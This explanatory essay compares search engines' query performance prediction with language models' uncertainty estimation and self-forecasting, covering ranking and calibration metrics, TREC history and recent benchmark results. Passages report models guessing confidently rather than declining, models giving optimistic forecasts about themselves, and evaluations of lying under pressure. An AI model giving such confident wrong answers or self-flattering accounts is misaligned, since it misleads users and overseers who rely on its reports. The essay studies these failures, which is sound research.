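# What predicting search engine failure teaches about predicting language model failure

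## What it means to predict a failure, in search and in language models

Query performance prediction (QPP) is the task of estimating how well a search system does on a query when nobody has checked the results. Researchers in information retrieval, the field that studies search engines, have worked on it since about 2000. A search engine that could detect its bad result lists could reword the query, pass it to another system or warn the user. Handling queries differently according to their predicted difficulty is called selective processing.

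Language models raise the same problem, because a model such as GPT or Claude will answer nearly any question, often in the same assured prose whether the answer is right or wrong. Researchers who try to tell the right answers from the wrong ones call their subject uncertainty estimation, confidence or self-knowledge, and they have mostly worked separately from search researchers. The two groups define failure differently and score their predictions on different scales, so results from one field need some translation before the other can use them.

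### How search researchers score a ranked list

Suppose someone in an old house wants to know whether the lead pipes make the tap water unsafe. This is their information need, or topic. They might type the query "lead pipes water". Another person with the same need might type "is old plumbing poisonous", and the two queries are called variants. The search system compares the query with its collection, a fixed set of documents such as a newspaper archive, and returns a ranked list with the best matches first. Some of those documents will be about lead poisoning, but others will only share words with the query, such as an article on who will lead the water company.

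To find out how good the list is, a person reads documents and decides whether each one meets the information need. This decision is called a relevance judgment. It depends on the need, not on the words typed, so the article about the water company is not relevant however many of those words it contains. Judging is slow, so in a large collection assessors usually read only the top-ranked documents from several systems, and the rest count as not relevant.

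Average precision (AP) turns the judgments into one number between 0 and 1. Go down the list, stop at each relevant document, and work out what share of the documents so far were relevant. Then add up those shares and divide by the number of relevant documents in the whole collection. Say there are three, and the system put them at ranks 1, 3 and 6:

| Rank of relevant document | Relevant so far | Share |
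|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |

The shares add up to 2.17, and a third of that gives an AP of 0.72. If the system had missed the third document, its share would be zero and AP would drop to 0.56. With the same three documents at ranks 20, 50 and 100, AP would be 0.04. MAP, the mean of AP over many topics, is a common overall grade for a search system.

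This scale has no threshold that separates success from failure. A list with one relevant document at the top and the other two missing gets an AP of 0.33, which would be fine for a reader who wanted a single good article but not for a lawyer who needed all three. Search researchers therefore tend to describe queries as harder or easier, and rarely as failed.

Query performance prediction (QPP) is usually defined as estimating search effectiveness without human relevance judgments. *Report on the 1st Workshop on Query Performance Prediction* (Faggioli, Ferro and colleagues, 2023) takes this definition from an earlier survey. A predictor is any rule or model that outputs such an estimate. It has no access to the judgments for the query it is assessing, but researchers need them afterwards to evaluate the predictor.

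### What counts as failure for a language model

The ground truth for a factual question is a reference answer, and the simplest grading has two outcomes, right and wrong. A language model can also decline to answer. This third outcome matters here because a model that declines has in effect predicted its own failure.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built a test around this in *AA-Omniscience*. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that measures the performance of AI models. The researchers instruct the model to answer only if it is confident, and tell it that declining is better than answering wrongly. The model has no search engine or other tools, and another language model grades each reply. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" counts as partially correct, "28.0"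 as incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain without checking a source as not attempted.

From these grades the test derives a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

The figure is the percentage of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get fully right, so it is close to the rate at which the model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. A separate index, from −100 to 100, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones.

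At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models had an index above zero. GPT-5 at its high effort setting answered 39% of the questions correctly and guessed on 81% of the rest, so about half of all its replies were wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much smaller model, answered just 16% correctly but guessed on only 26% of the rest.

Those figures are out of date, and current models know far more. The benchmark's current version has 3,000 private questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public and added new ones, so the 2025 and 2026 rates are not strictly comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, gives guessing rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial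 Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from mid-November, gives rates for two newer OpenAI models, both at maximum effort, of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Only one model gets a larger share of questions right than GPT-6.2 Astra, but GPT-6.2 Astra still guesses at most of the questions it doesn't get right.

Comparing the models requires their accuracy and index scores as well as their guessing rates. Carbon answers 58% of the questions correctly and its guessing rate is 11%, so it answers about 5% of all questions wrongly. Opus 5.5 has an index of 48 and a guessing rate of 50%, which means it gets roughly 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus gives more correct answers than Carbon but also makes more than three times as many errors. Carbon leads on the index, 54 to 48, because the index subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one.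 If it subtracted only a quarter as much, Opus would lead by about 61 to 57.

A low guessing rate doesn't show that a model can predict its own errors either. If a model that would get 50 of 100 questions right declines 90 of them at random, it will give about five right answers and five wrong ones. Its guessing rate will be only about 5%, even though its refusals had nothing to do with which questions it could answer. The rate depends on both how often a model declines and how well it selects the questions to decline. A risk-coverage curve separates the two by plotting the error rate on the questions a system still answers as it declines more of them. The measures described later also separate them.

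### Before the system runs, or after

Both fields classify predictors by when they run. In search, a pre-retrieval predictor uses only the query and statistics about the collection, such as how many documents contain each query word. The system already needs these counts to search, so the prediction takes very little extra computation. A post-retrieval predictor runs after the search and can also use the ranked documents and their scores. It has much more information, but it requires at least one search, plus any time needed to analyze the top documents or run more searches for comparison.

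For language models, the matching terms are pre-generation and post-generation. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) writes the first as U(x), the uncertainty about a question x alone, and the second as U(x, y), the uncertainty about the question together with a particular answer y. One of the paper's pre-generation methods asks the model whether it can answer the question accurately, yes or no, and takes the probability it gives to "Yes". The model processes the question once and generates none of the answer. A post-generation method has to generate the answer first, and some methods generate several answers to the same question to compare them.

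Predicting failure before running the system matters more for language models than it did for search engines. Running a query against an index takes little computation, so a search engine loses little by waiting for its results before predicting. Running a language model takes much more. Answers are often much longer than questions, and Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that agentic workflows, in which a model works through many steps with tools, cost 5 to 25 times as much per query as a simple prompt. A system that predicts failure before the run can avoid that wasted work by sending the question to a larger model, searching for documents or declining to answer.

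Waiting until a language model has answered can improve the prediction, because language models often choose their words partly at random. A search system normally returns the same list each time it gets the same query, so predictions made before and after the search concern the same result. But a language model may answer the same question correctly only six times out of ten. The best possible prediction before generation is then 0.6, whether the answer turns out to be right or wrong. Only a predictor that sees the answer has a chance of telling which it is. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a question as within the model's knowledge if the model answers it correctly when it always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). This makes the outcome repeatable, though they grant that it may not show the model at its best.

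### Scoring a predictor of search quality

To test a search predictor, researchers take a set of queries with relevance judgments, compute the true AP for each, and measure how well the predictions line up with it. Suppose four queries came out like this:

| Query | True AP | Predictor's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 9 |
| B | 0.40 | 3 |
| C | 0.25 | 4 |
| D | 0.10 | 2 |

Kendall's tau depends only on order. The four queries make six pairs. In five of them, the query with the higher AP also has the higher predicted score, but the predictor reverses B and C. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, which here is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. It is 1 for identical orderings, −1 for opposite orderings, and near 0 for unrelated ones.

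Pearson correlation also accounts for the distances between values. It measures how closely the points would fall along a straight line if we plotted predicted score against AP. To compute it, we multiply each query's difference from the average score by its difference from the average AP, add up the products, and divide by the square root of (the sum of squared score differences × the sum of squared AP differences). Here that gives 0.92, mostly because query A has by far the highest score and AP. If A's score were 5 instead of 9, the order would be the same and tau would still be 0.67, but Pearson would fall to 0.83.

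Neither measure depends on the predictor's units. A score of 9 is not a possible value of AP, and predicting the AP of a fifth query with a score of 6 would require first fitting a line through the other four queries in the table. This is convenient for comparing predictors, which can output anything from word counts to logarithms. It also means that a predictor can do very well in the search literature without estimating how good a result list will be.

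### Scoring a predictor of right and wrong answers

With only two outcomes, most of the pairs that tau counts in search would be ties. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) uses only the pairs with one success and one failure, and measures how often the predictor gave the success the higher score. For example, if three right answers have confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer has the higher score in five of the six mixed pairs. The exception is the pair with the right answer at 0.6 and the wrong one at 0.7. AUROC is therefore 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83, while guessing would give 0.5.

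The pairs are counted the same way as in the search example, where five in six were also in order and tau was 0.67. Ties aside, doubling an AUROC and subtracting 1 puts it on tau's scale from −1 to 1. This helps when comparing results across the two fields, because an AUROC of 0.65 sounds respectable but is 0.30 on tau's scale.

Calibration, by contrast, requires a model's stated confidence to match how often it is right. If a model gives 80% confidence to each of a hundred answers, about eighty should be right. Researchers usually measure calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). They group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the actual success rate, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. For example, if a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets 35 right, the gap is 20 points. If it gives another 50 at 60%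 confidence and gets 25 right, the gap is 10 points, and its ECE across all 100 answers is 15 points.

A predictor can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated. If the five confidence scores above were changed to 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.93, in the same order, AUROC would still be 0.83. But average confidence would be about 97%, and only three of the five answers are right. Someone who rechecks the two lowest-scoring answers would still recheck the same two, but someone who trusts every answer scored above 90% would accept both errors.

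Chen and colleagues tested two versions of the yes-or-no method on trivia questions, using Phi-3-mini, a small model from 2024. One version reads the probability of "Yes" at the model's last layer and the question's last token, and the other takes a plain average over many layers and tokens. The two versions rank questions about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.649 and 0.641, but their calibration errors are 5.4 and 17.0 points.

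The same results also include the opposite case. On the trivia questions, a measure called Internal Semantic Similarity had a calibration error of only 0.3 points, by far the lowest of the methods compared, but its AUROC was 0.487, no better than chance. This can happen when a predictor gives nearly every question the same score and that score happens to match the overall success rate. Luck seems the likely explanation, since the same measure's calibration error was 35.2 points on a set of school mathematics problems.

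Bad calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. Given enough questions with known answers, one can work out that answers this model marks "97%" are right 60% of the time, and relabel the scores. Relabelling that keeps the scores in the same order cannot improve a poor ranking. The new labels may also be wrong when the questions change, as the mathematics result suggests. Some recent scoring methods combine correctness and confidence in one number. The Decision Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) released in November, gives each question a score between 0 and 100. A right answer always scores above 50 and a wrong one below, and the model's confidence moves the score within that half of the scale.

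### Why the fields chose different measures

Much of the difference follows from the ground truth. AP takes many values, so the order of the queries is informative, and a correlation uses all of that information. A probability of success would have no meaning for AP without a cut-off, say 0.1, which would treat an AP of 0.11 and one of 0.9 as the same success. Short factual answers are already either right or wrong, so a probability of success has a clear meaning and can be checked against the outcomes, which makes calibration worth asking for.

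The contrast is not sharp, because both search engines and language models can fail partly or completely. The coal coke answer of "25" was partially correct, but the test's accuracy figure counts it as not correct. A long answer with twenty claims, three of them false, looks more like a ranked list with some bad documents than like a quiz reply. In search, a person looking for one particular document either finds it or doesn't.

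Search researchers also have doubts about using correlation to evaluate predictors. At the first QPP++ workshop, held in Dublin in April 2023, about twenty participants chose the evaluation of predictors as the field's main challenge, according to the report by Faggioli and colleagues. Earlier studies had found that correlations were unreliable when the search system, the collection or the predictor changed, and that a high correlation need not lead to better search results. The participants wanted papers to state whether a predictor is meant to sort queries by difficulty or to predict actual performance, which is almost the same as the distinction between ranking and calibration. They also wanted predictors tested on practical tasks, including deciding when not to provide an answer.

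### Recent contact between the fields

The organisers of the next workshop, QPP++ 2025, held in Lucca that April, put large language models in its title. In their call for papers, they asked how to predict the quality of the text a model generates from a prompt. They also asked whether QPP could help decide when to rely on the retrieved documents in retrieval-augmented generation, where a language model answers from documents that a search system has found. But four of the five papers on the programme dealt with search, and the fifth was about image generation.

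Language model researchers have borrowed little from research on search. Chen and colleagues say their work is the first, to their knowledge, to formally define uncertainty at the level of the query, and the earlier work they discuss is all about language models. By then, researchers working on pre-retrieval prediction had been studying a very similar question about search engines for about twenty years.

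A special issue of *ACM Transactions on Information Systems* followed in 2026. In the abstract of *Introduction to the Special Issue on Query Performance Prediction*, Faggioli, Ganguly and colleagues describe QPP as growing into a broader framework for estimating uncertainty and reliability. Some of the issue's papers use language models to predict the quality of search results. Others predict something else, such as the reliability of retrieval-augmented generation.

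## People, search systems and language models asked which questions will be hard

In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested whether people could tell in advance which topics search engines would do badly on. Each year, research groups in NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) run their systems on a shared set of topics and a shared collection, and NIST's assessors judge the results. For the sixth conference, TREC-6, nine NIST staff members read the topics and labelled each one hard, middling or easy. The best of the nine reached a correlation of only 0.26 with actual average precision (AP). The staff also disagreed with each other, and the highest correlation between any two people's labels was 0.39.

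Even the best result could be due to chance, because if nine people labelled 50 topics at random, the best of them would reach a Pearson correlation of 0.26 about a quarter of the time. The low agreement suggests that the staff had no shared idea of what makes a topic hard. They also had to judge from the wording of the topics alone. Harman and Buckley (2009), in *Overview of the Reliable Information Access Workshop*, describe difficulty as the result of interaction between the topic, the collection and the search system. They add that earlier experiments had found no correlation between a topic's difficulty and its number of relevant documents.

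### Explaining failures afterwards

Over TREC's first seven years, average retrieval effectiveness roughly doubled and then levelled off. Harman and Buckley attributed much of this plateau to variation between topics, because new techniques that helped on some topics hurt on others. In the summer of 2003, 28 people from 12 organisations took part in the six-week Reliable Information Access workshop to find out why.

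Participants analysed 45 topics, mostly ones on which the systems scored below average and differed widely from one another. For each topic, they took the results of one of six systems, spent an hour or more reading the relevant documents it had missed and the irrelevant ones it had ranked high, and then compared their findings. Each topic took 11 to 40 person-hours.

The participants expected the systems to fail for different reasons, since the systems were retrieving different documents. But on 39 of the 45 topics, nearly all the systems failed for the same reason. Chris Buckley sorted the topics into ten categories:

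| What went wrong | Topics | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing much; the systems did well | 1 | In vitro fertilization |
| Technical slips | 2 | Most systems did not match "Antarctica" with "Antarctic" |
| All systems stressed one part and missed a required word | 7 | Stolen or forged art, with too little weight on "art" |
| All systems stressed one part and missed another part | 14 | Ocean sensing from space, with too little weight on the ocean |
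| Some systems stressed one part, some another | 5 | Disasters in transport tunnels |
| All systems stressed an irrelevant part | 2 | Species protection outside the US, where systems stressed US efforts |
| A general word needed expanding | 4 | Ships lost because of weather |
| The relationship between query words mattered | 2 | How much sugar Cuba exports, and to whom |
| The systems missed a difficult idea | 7 | New methods of making steel |
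| Two parts needed to appear close together | 1 | Countries where tourism is increasing |

The first five categories cover 29 topics. Buckley thought existing techniques could improve the results for these topics if a system could identify each topic's category. Predicting the category is harder than predicting whether a search will go badly, but it is more useful because a missing word and a badly stemmed word need different remedies.

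The agreement between systems is convincing, because the workshop deliberately picked topics on which their scores differed. The explanations are less secure, because the categories were one person's work and the participants ran out of time to test most of their explanations by changing the systems. Their one check was a program that used the relevance judgments to build a near-optimal query for each topic. Participants often blamed a failure on a word the system had missed or given too little weight, and the optimised query contradicted them surprisingly often. So experts could misdiagnose a failure even when they had both the results and the relevance judgments.

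In *Why do Successful Search Systems Fail for Some Topics*, Savoy (2007) analysed poor results from 151 queries on French news articles and sorted the causes into six categories. Here too, the causes differed from those that Savoy's students had suggested beforehand.

### Search systems ranking their own results

In 2003, NIST started the Robust track, a shared task at TREC. Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2003 Robust Retrieval Track* describes its goal as making search technology more consistent by focusing on topics where systems did badly. An average score can hide these failures, and good results on other people's searches don't help a user whose own search finds nothing. The first year's results showed that tuning a system for its average score mostly improved topics it already handled well, sometimes at the expense of the worst ones.

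In 2004 the track added a prediction task. With each run, which was one system's results for every topic, the group had to rank all 250 topics from the one it expected the system to do best on to the one it expected it to do worst on. NIST hoped that systems would eventually use such predictions to treat hard topics differently. Voorhees and Buckland, in *The Thirteenth Text REtrieval Conference, TREC 2004*, report that 14 groups submitted 110 runs on a collection of about 528,000 documents. NIST later dropped one topic that had no relevant documents.

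Groups could use any prediction method. Most of the methods described in NIST's *Proceedings* (2004) used statistics about the query words or features of the results. Queens College in New York, for example, trained a regression model on simple features such as how many documents contained each query word.

The best run came from the University of Illinois at Chicago. Its Kendall's tau between the predicted and actual order of topics was 0.623, which means it put about 81% of topic pairs in the right order. Fourteen of the 110 runs had a negative tau, so reversing their predictions would have improved them.

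The track's rules may have made the task easier than it would be in practice. Of the 249 scored topics, 200 came from earlier years, and groups already had the relevance judgments for them. Voorhees and Buckland state that groups could train their systems on these topics in any way they wanted, as long as they didn't use the judgments while producing the submitted runs. The published tau covers these topics and the 49 new ones together. The tau of 0.623 also doesn't show that the systems predicted difficulty better than NIST's staff had. The staff used three labels to say how hard topics would be in general, while each system ranked the topics by how well it expected to do on them and could look at its own search results first.

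### The same topics on another collection

In 2005 NIST had groups run 50 topics on which systems had done poorly in earlier years on a new collection. NIST's *TREC 2005 Robust Track Guidelines* (2005) describe the collection as 1,033,461 news articles from the New York Times, the Associated Press and Xinhua. Different assessors judged the results. If difficulty depended mainly on the topic, the hardest topics on the old collection should also have been the hardest on the new one.

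NIST compared the two collections by ranking the topics on each by median AP, across runs that used the topic's one-sentence description as the query. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.326, so about a third of all pairs of topics reversed their order. The topic on Antarctic exploration and research fell from second easiest to 37th, and another rose from 48th to 12th. Most topics also had a higher median than before, even though NIST had chosen them for being hard.

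Some groups had trained their predictors on the old collection, and most of these attempts failed. The track summary in NIST's *Proceedings* (2005) concludes that methods trained on other test collections do not generalize well. The Queens College group did not trust its predictions enough to use them to improve its searches. Even knowing which old documents were relevant was of limited help. When IBM's laboratory in Haifa added words from those documents to its queries, its results got worse.

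The low tau reflects more than the change of collection. All 50 topics were hard, and a ranking of similar items is easier to disturb. The search systems and the assessors had also changed between the two years. The new judgments were also flawed. Assessors read the top 55 documents from each of the selected runs, too few for such a large collection, and most of the documents they read contained words from the topic's title. On average, a title word appeared in about 72% of the known relevant documents, compared with 59% in the old collection.

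One run, from Buckley's company Sabir Research, used queries built from the old judgments and found many relevant documents that no other group had found. When NIST rescored the run as if nobody had judged those documents, its MAP fell by 23%. A future system would get no credit for finding similar documents that nobody had judged. Some topics may therefore have moved in the difficulty ranking because of which documents the assessors happened to read. A predictor that missed such a move would be wrong only about the judgments, not about how hard the topic was.

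### Measuring whether a predictor finds the worst topics

The Robust track also exposed a problem with Kendall's tau. The track's purpose was to find the topics on which searches would go badly, but tau counts a mistake in the order of two very successful topics as heavily as a mistake about a failure. NIST therefore introduced another measure, the area between two MAP curves.

To compute it, drop the topics one at a time, hardest first, and work out the MAP of those that remain. Do this once in the true order of difficulty and once in the predicted order. Suppose five topics have APs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, and the predictor puts them in the order 0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, hardest first:

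| Topics dropped | MAP, true order | MAP, predicted order | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.450 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.567 | 0.400 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.550 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 |

The first mistake has little effect, because the predictor drops the second-worst topic instead of the worst. The next is much more serious, because the predictor drops a topic with an AP of 0.6 and keeps the one with 0.1, which erases all the progress from the first drop. The gaps add up to 0.292, and a perfect predictor would score 0.

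In 2004 the track stopped after dropping the 50 worst of 249 topics, and in 2005 after dropping half of that year's 50, which keeps the measure focused on the failures. A second predictor might order the five topics 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4. Both predictors have a tau of 0.4, since each gets three of the ten pairs wrong. But after two drops the second predictor has removed the two worst topics, so it has no gap.

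According to Voorhees and Buckland, 22 of the 110 runs in 2004 had an area of 0.5 or less, and 30 had an area above 1.0. An area of 0.5 over 50 dropped topics is an average gap of 0.01 in MAP. A run with a MAP of 0.31 that dropped topics at random would have an area of about 1.8 at most, so many of the 30 runs above 1.0 were probably closer to random than to perfect prediction. The runs with the best areas often did not have the best taus.

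The measure is almost the same as one that machine learning researchers compute from the risk-coverage curve of a model that can decline to answer. Let a search system's error on a topic be 1 − AP. When the system drops *k* of *n* topics, its coverage (the share it keeps) is (*n* − *k*) ÷ *n*, and its risk is 1 minus the MAP of the remaining topics. The gap between the predicted and the best possible risk therefore equals the gap between the two MAP curves at every point.

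The excess area under the risk-coverage curve is that gap averaged over all levels of coverage. In the example, the average risk is 0.500 in the predicted order and 0.442 in the true order. The excess is 0.058, which is the 0.292 from the table divided by five. Apart from this scaling, the main difference from NIST's measure is that NIST stopped dropping topics partway through. The calculation works for AP as well as for right-or-wrong answers.

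The two measures also share a weakness. In 2005 NIST found that the area depended strongly on how good the search results were. A run that did badly on nearly every topic got a small area because its two curves had little room to separate, and a small area looks like good prediction. NIST suggested dividing the area by the run's overall MAP.

The excess area is misleading in a similar way. If a language model would answer a fraction *a* of the questions correctly but declines questions at random, its error rate on the rest stays at 1 − *a* however many it declines. If it predicted its failures perfectly, it would first decline the questions it would get wrong, so its error rate at coverage *c* would be (*c* − *a*) ÷ *c*, reaching zero when *c* falls to *a*. The excess area is the area between these two curves, −*a* ln *a*, which is 0.35 for a model with 50% accuracy, 0.09 at 90% and 0.01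 at 99%. The model's confidence is worthless in all three cases, but the score improves because the model makes fewer mistakes. A more accurate model can therefore have a smaller excess area than a less accurate one even if it is worse at predicting its failures.

### Language models forecasting their own behaviour

A search engine can't answer questions about how well it will do, so engineers have to build predictors for it. Language models readily answer such questions. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether these answers contain any information about the particular model giving them.

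The researchers used nine behavioural evaluations and twelve model set-ups from six laboratories. Each evaluation measures the rate of a behaviour under a range of conditions. In one, the researchers push back against a model's correct answers to multiple-choice questions and record how often it abandons them, with each academic subject as a condition. The model then predicts its rate for each condition, and the researchers compute the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured rates. A model that gives the same prediction for every condition scores zero. Llama 3.3 70B did this on the pushback test, predicting that it would never abandon a correct answer in any subject.

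The researchers varied the information available to the model. At first it saw only a description of the situation. In another version it also saw its own measured rates under other conditions, and in a third it saw the exact test questions. They compared its predictions with answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general" and with predictions from other models. The average correlations were:

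| Information given | Model asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Prediction from other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The model's own record | 0.19 | not tested | 0.28 |
| Exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

In the first and third rows, the last column shows the average of the other models' predictions about themselves. In the second row, it shows the prediction of one outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, which read the same record.

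More information clearly improved the predictions, but asking a model about itself did not. Models that could see the exact questions did about as well when asked about AI agents in general as when asked about themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 also made better use of a model's record than the model itself did. The figure of 0.35 is weaker evidence than it appears, because averaging several predictions cancels some of their individual errors. A fairer test compares each model's answers with its own behaviour and with that of the other models. The correlation was 0.27 for its own behaviour and 0.25 for the others', so the answers described other models almost as well as the model that gave them.

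Most of the nine evaluations are about conduct, such as lying under pressure or breaking a company's policy. The one called Capability is about which subjects a model finds hard, so it is the closest to predicting failure. When models forecast their own results from a description alone, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.06 with the actual results. The correlation was 0.43 when they saw the questions, and 0.40 when they were asked about AI agents in general. Other models' actual results were a far better predictor than any of these forecasts, with a correlation of 0.83.

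The same subjects therefore tend to be hard for different language models, much as the search systems in the 2003 workshop tended to fail on a topic for the same reason. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in Capability was specific to the individual model. Self-knowledge could therefore add little to a model's forecasts, so this evaluation is weak evidence on whether models have it. But the models also did poorly at a simpler task. They could have forecast their own results quite well just from what is hard for other language models, and their forecasts were much less accurate than that.

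Asking a model about itself also biased the answers in its favour. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, predictions from a description alone were 15 percentage points lower when the model was asked about itself than about AI agents in general. On Capability, where a high rate is good, predictions were higher when the model was asked about itself. A model's answer about whether it will succeed is therefore likely to be somewhat optimistic. Asking about a typical AI agent instead avoids much of this bias without making the forecast less accurate.

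Larger models did not clearly do better. The study tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without brief reasoning before the answer. On the four evaluations suitable for comparison, their unaided self-reports had an average correlation 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models. The 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is possible. Reasoning improved predictions from the exact questions for two of the three models, but it improved predictions about AI agents in general by a similar amount.

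Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the behaviour they had trained on, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before. The improvement did not carry over broadly to other evaluations. Search groups found a similar limit in 2005, when predictors trained on one collection failed on the next.

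Binder and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Looking Inward* (2025). They trained models to predict properties of their own responses to single prompts, and took the results as evidence that a model has privileged access to itself. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that both findings could be right. The property of a single response may already be present in the model's computation when it reads the prompt, and training could teach the model to report it. A rate across hundreds of situations is not present in any one computation, so the model would need to have learned it as a fact. If they are right, a model may estimate its failure rate poorly but still have some indication that it is about to get a particular question wrong.

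## Predicting from the question alone: term statistics and question-only signals

Before it runs a search, a search engine has only the query and a table of word counts for its collection. A language model has more information before it answers, because reading the question produces a large set of internal numbers. Researchers in both fields have tried to predict failure from this information. On single questions, language models are more predictable than their poor forecasts of their own failure rates would suggest.

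### Rare words in search

Hauff (2010), in *Predicting the Effectiveness of Queries and Retrieval Systems*, sorts pre-retrieval predictors into four groups by what they measure: how specific the query words are, how ambiguous they are, how closely they relate to each other, and how unevenly they are spread over the documents. The first and last groups contain the best-known predictors.

Specificity usually means inverse document frequency (IDF). If a collection has N documents and df of them contain a word, then

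IDF = ln(N ÷ df)

A word that occurs in every document has an IDF of zero, since it can't separate relevant documents from the rest. Predictors use either the average IDF of the query words (AvIDF) or the highest (MaxIDF). The maximum makes sense if one distinctive word is enough to find the right documents.

IDF doesn't depend on how often a word occurs within the documents that contain it. A document that mentions poisoning once in passing counts as much as one about nothing else. Zhao and colleagues added this information in a measure called collection query similarity (SCQ), where cf is the word's total number of occurrences in the collection:

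SCQ = (1 + ln cf) × ln(1 + N ÷ df)

MaxSCQ is the highest SCQ of any word in the query. Take the query "lead poisoning" and a toy collection of 1,000 documents:

| Word | Documents with the word | Total occurrences | IDF | SCQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lead | 200 | 300 | 1.61 | 12.0 |
| poisoning | 10 | 40 | 4.61 | 21.6 |

AvIDF is 3.11, MaxIDF is 4.61 and MaxSCQ is 21.6. If "poisoning" occurred once in each of its ten documents, its IDF would be the same but its SCQ would drop to 15.2.

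The last measure, VAR, is the standard deviation of a word's weight across the documents that contain it. The weight rises with the number of times the word occurs in a document and with the word's IDF. MaxVAR is the highest VAR of any word in the query. Suppose the weight is the count times IDF. If each of the ten documents contains "poisoning" four times, VAR is zero, and the word doesn't help the system rank any of them above another. If two documents contain it 16 times and eight contain it once, the total is still 40, but VAR is 27.6, and the word helps the system rank those two above the rest.

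### How well word counts predict

Hauff tested these predictors on 400 short TREC queries and three collections: news articles, a general web crawl (WT10g), and over 25 million documents from US government websites (GOV2). The table shows Kendall's tau between each predictor and average precision for a standard search system.

| Predictor | News (150 queries) | Web (100) | Government (150) |
|---|---|---|---|
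| AvIDF | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| MaxIDF | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| MaxSCQ | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| MaxVAR | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Average word length | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

A tau of 0.41 means that MaxVAR put about 70% of query pairs in the right order, and 0.28 means 64%. This is better than chance and takes almost no time to calculate, but it would often be wrong about a particular query.

The results also varied a lot around these averages. Across separate sets of 50 queries, MaxVAR's tau ranged from 0.27 to 0.49. MaxSCQ's tau was 0.18 on one set of news queries and 0.47 on another, even though both sets searched the same collection. A test on only 50 queries could easily have given a misleading estimate of how good a predictor was.

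A predictor's correlation also depends on which search system it is tested on. On one set of 50 news queries, AvIDF had a Pearson correlation of 0.81 with the results of a basic system whose MAP was 0.11. With a better system, whose MAP was 0.23, the correlation fell to 0.59. This is probably because the basic system used little besides the word counts that AvIDF is made of, so it failed where those counts were unhelpful, while the better system had other ways to succeed. Hauff points out that one can raise a predictor's correlation by choosing the right search system, without improving the predictor.

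Predictors that score words one at a time also don't account for how the words combine. For example, "field" is common and ambiguous on its own but unambiguous in "political field". Because the 400 queries came from 400 different topics, these correlations don't show whether a predictor could choose between two wordings of the same information need. Thomas and colleagues tested that in 2017.

### Features of the wording, in 2005 and 2026

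Word counts ignore grammar. Mothe and Tanguy (2005), in *Linguistic Features to Predict Query Difficulty*, computed 16 linguistic features of TREC queries and compared them with the scores of past search systems on those queries. Only two features, the distance between grammatically linked words and the number of meanings a word has (polysemy), correlated significantly with the scores, and neither correlation was high.

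Polysemy was a poor predictor of result quality. Hauff counted the meanings of query words in WordNet, a lexical database, and expected more meanings to go with worse results. Tau was −0.12 on the news collection, −0.11 on the web collection and 0.03 on the government collection. The correlations were weak partly because many queries depended on names such as "Skoda" and "Nirvana", which were not in WordNet.

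Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, repeated the exercise for a language model on a far larger scale. They took 369,837 questions from 13 datasets and had a language model mark each one for 17 features known to confuse human readers. To reduce the effect of memorised test questions, they reworded each question six times and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the reworded versions. They labelled a question "safe" if all six answers passed an automatic check, "borderline" if one to three failed, and "risky" if four or more did.

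A regression then gave an odds ratio for each feature. An odds ratio of 2 means that the feature doubles the odds that a question falls into a worse category, with the other features held constant.

| Feature | Odds ratio | Kendall's tau with risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of specificity | 2.38 | 0.26 |
| Complex clauses | 1.76 | 0.15 |
| Negation | 1.36 | 0.03 |
| Words with several meanings | 1.10 | 0.10 |
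| Rare words | 1.10 | 0.05 |
| Answerability | 0.33 | −0.22 |

Polysemy is also a weak predictor here. Vagueness matters, which is broadly consistent with search, where a vague query gives the engine little information. But rare words, the basis of the best-known search predictors, make hardly any difference to GPT-4o.

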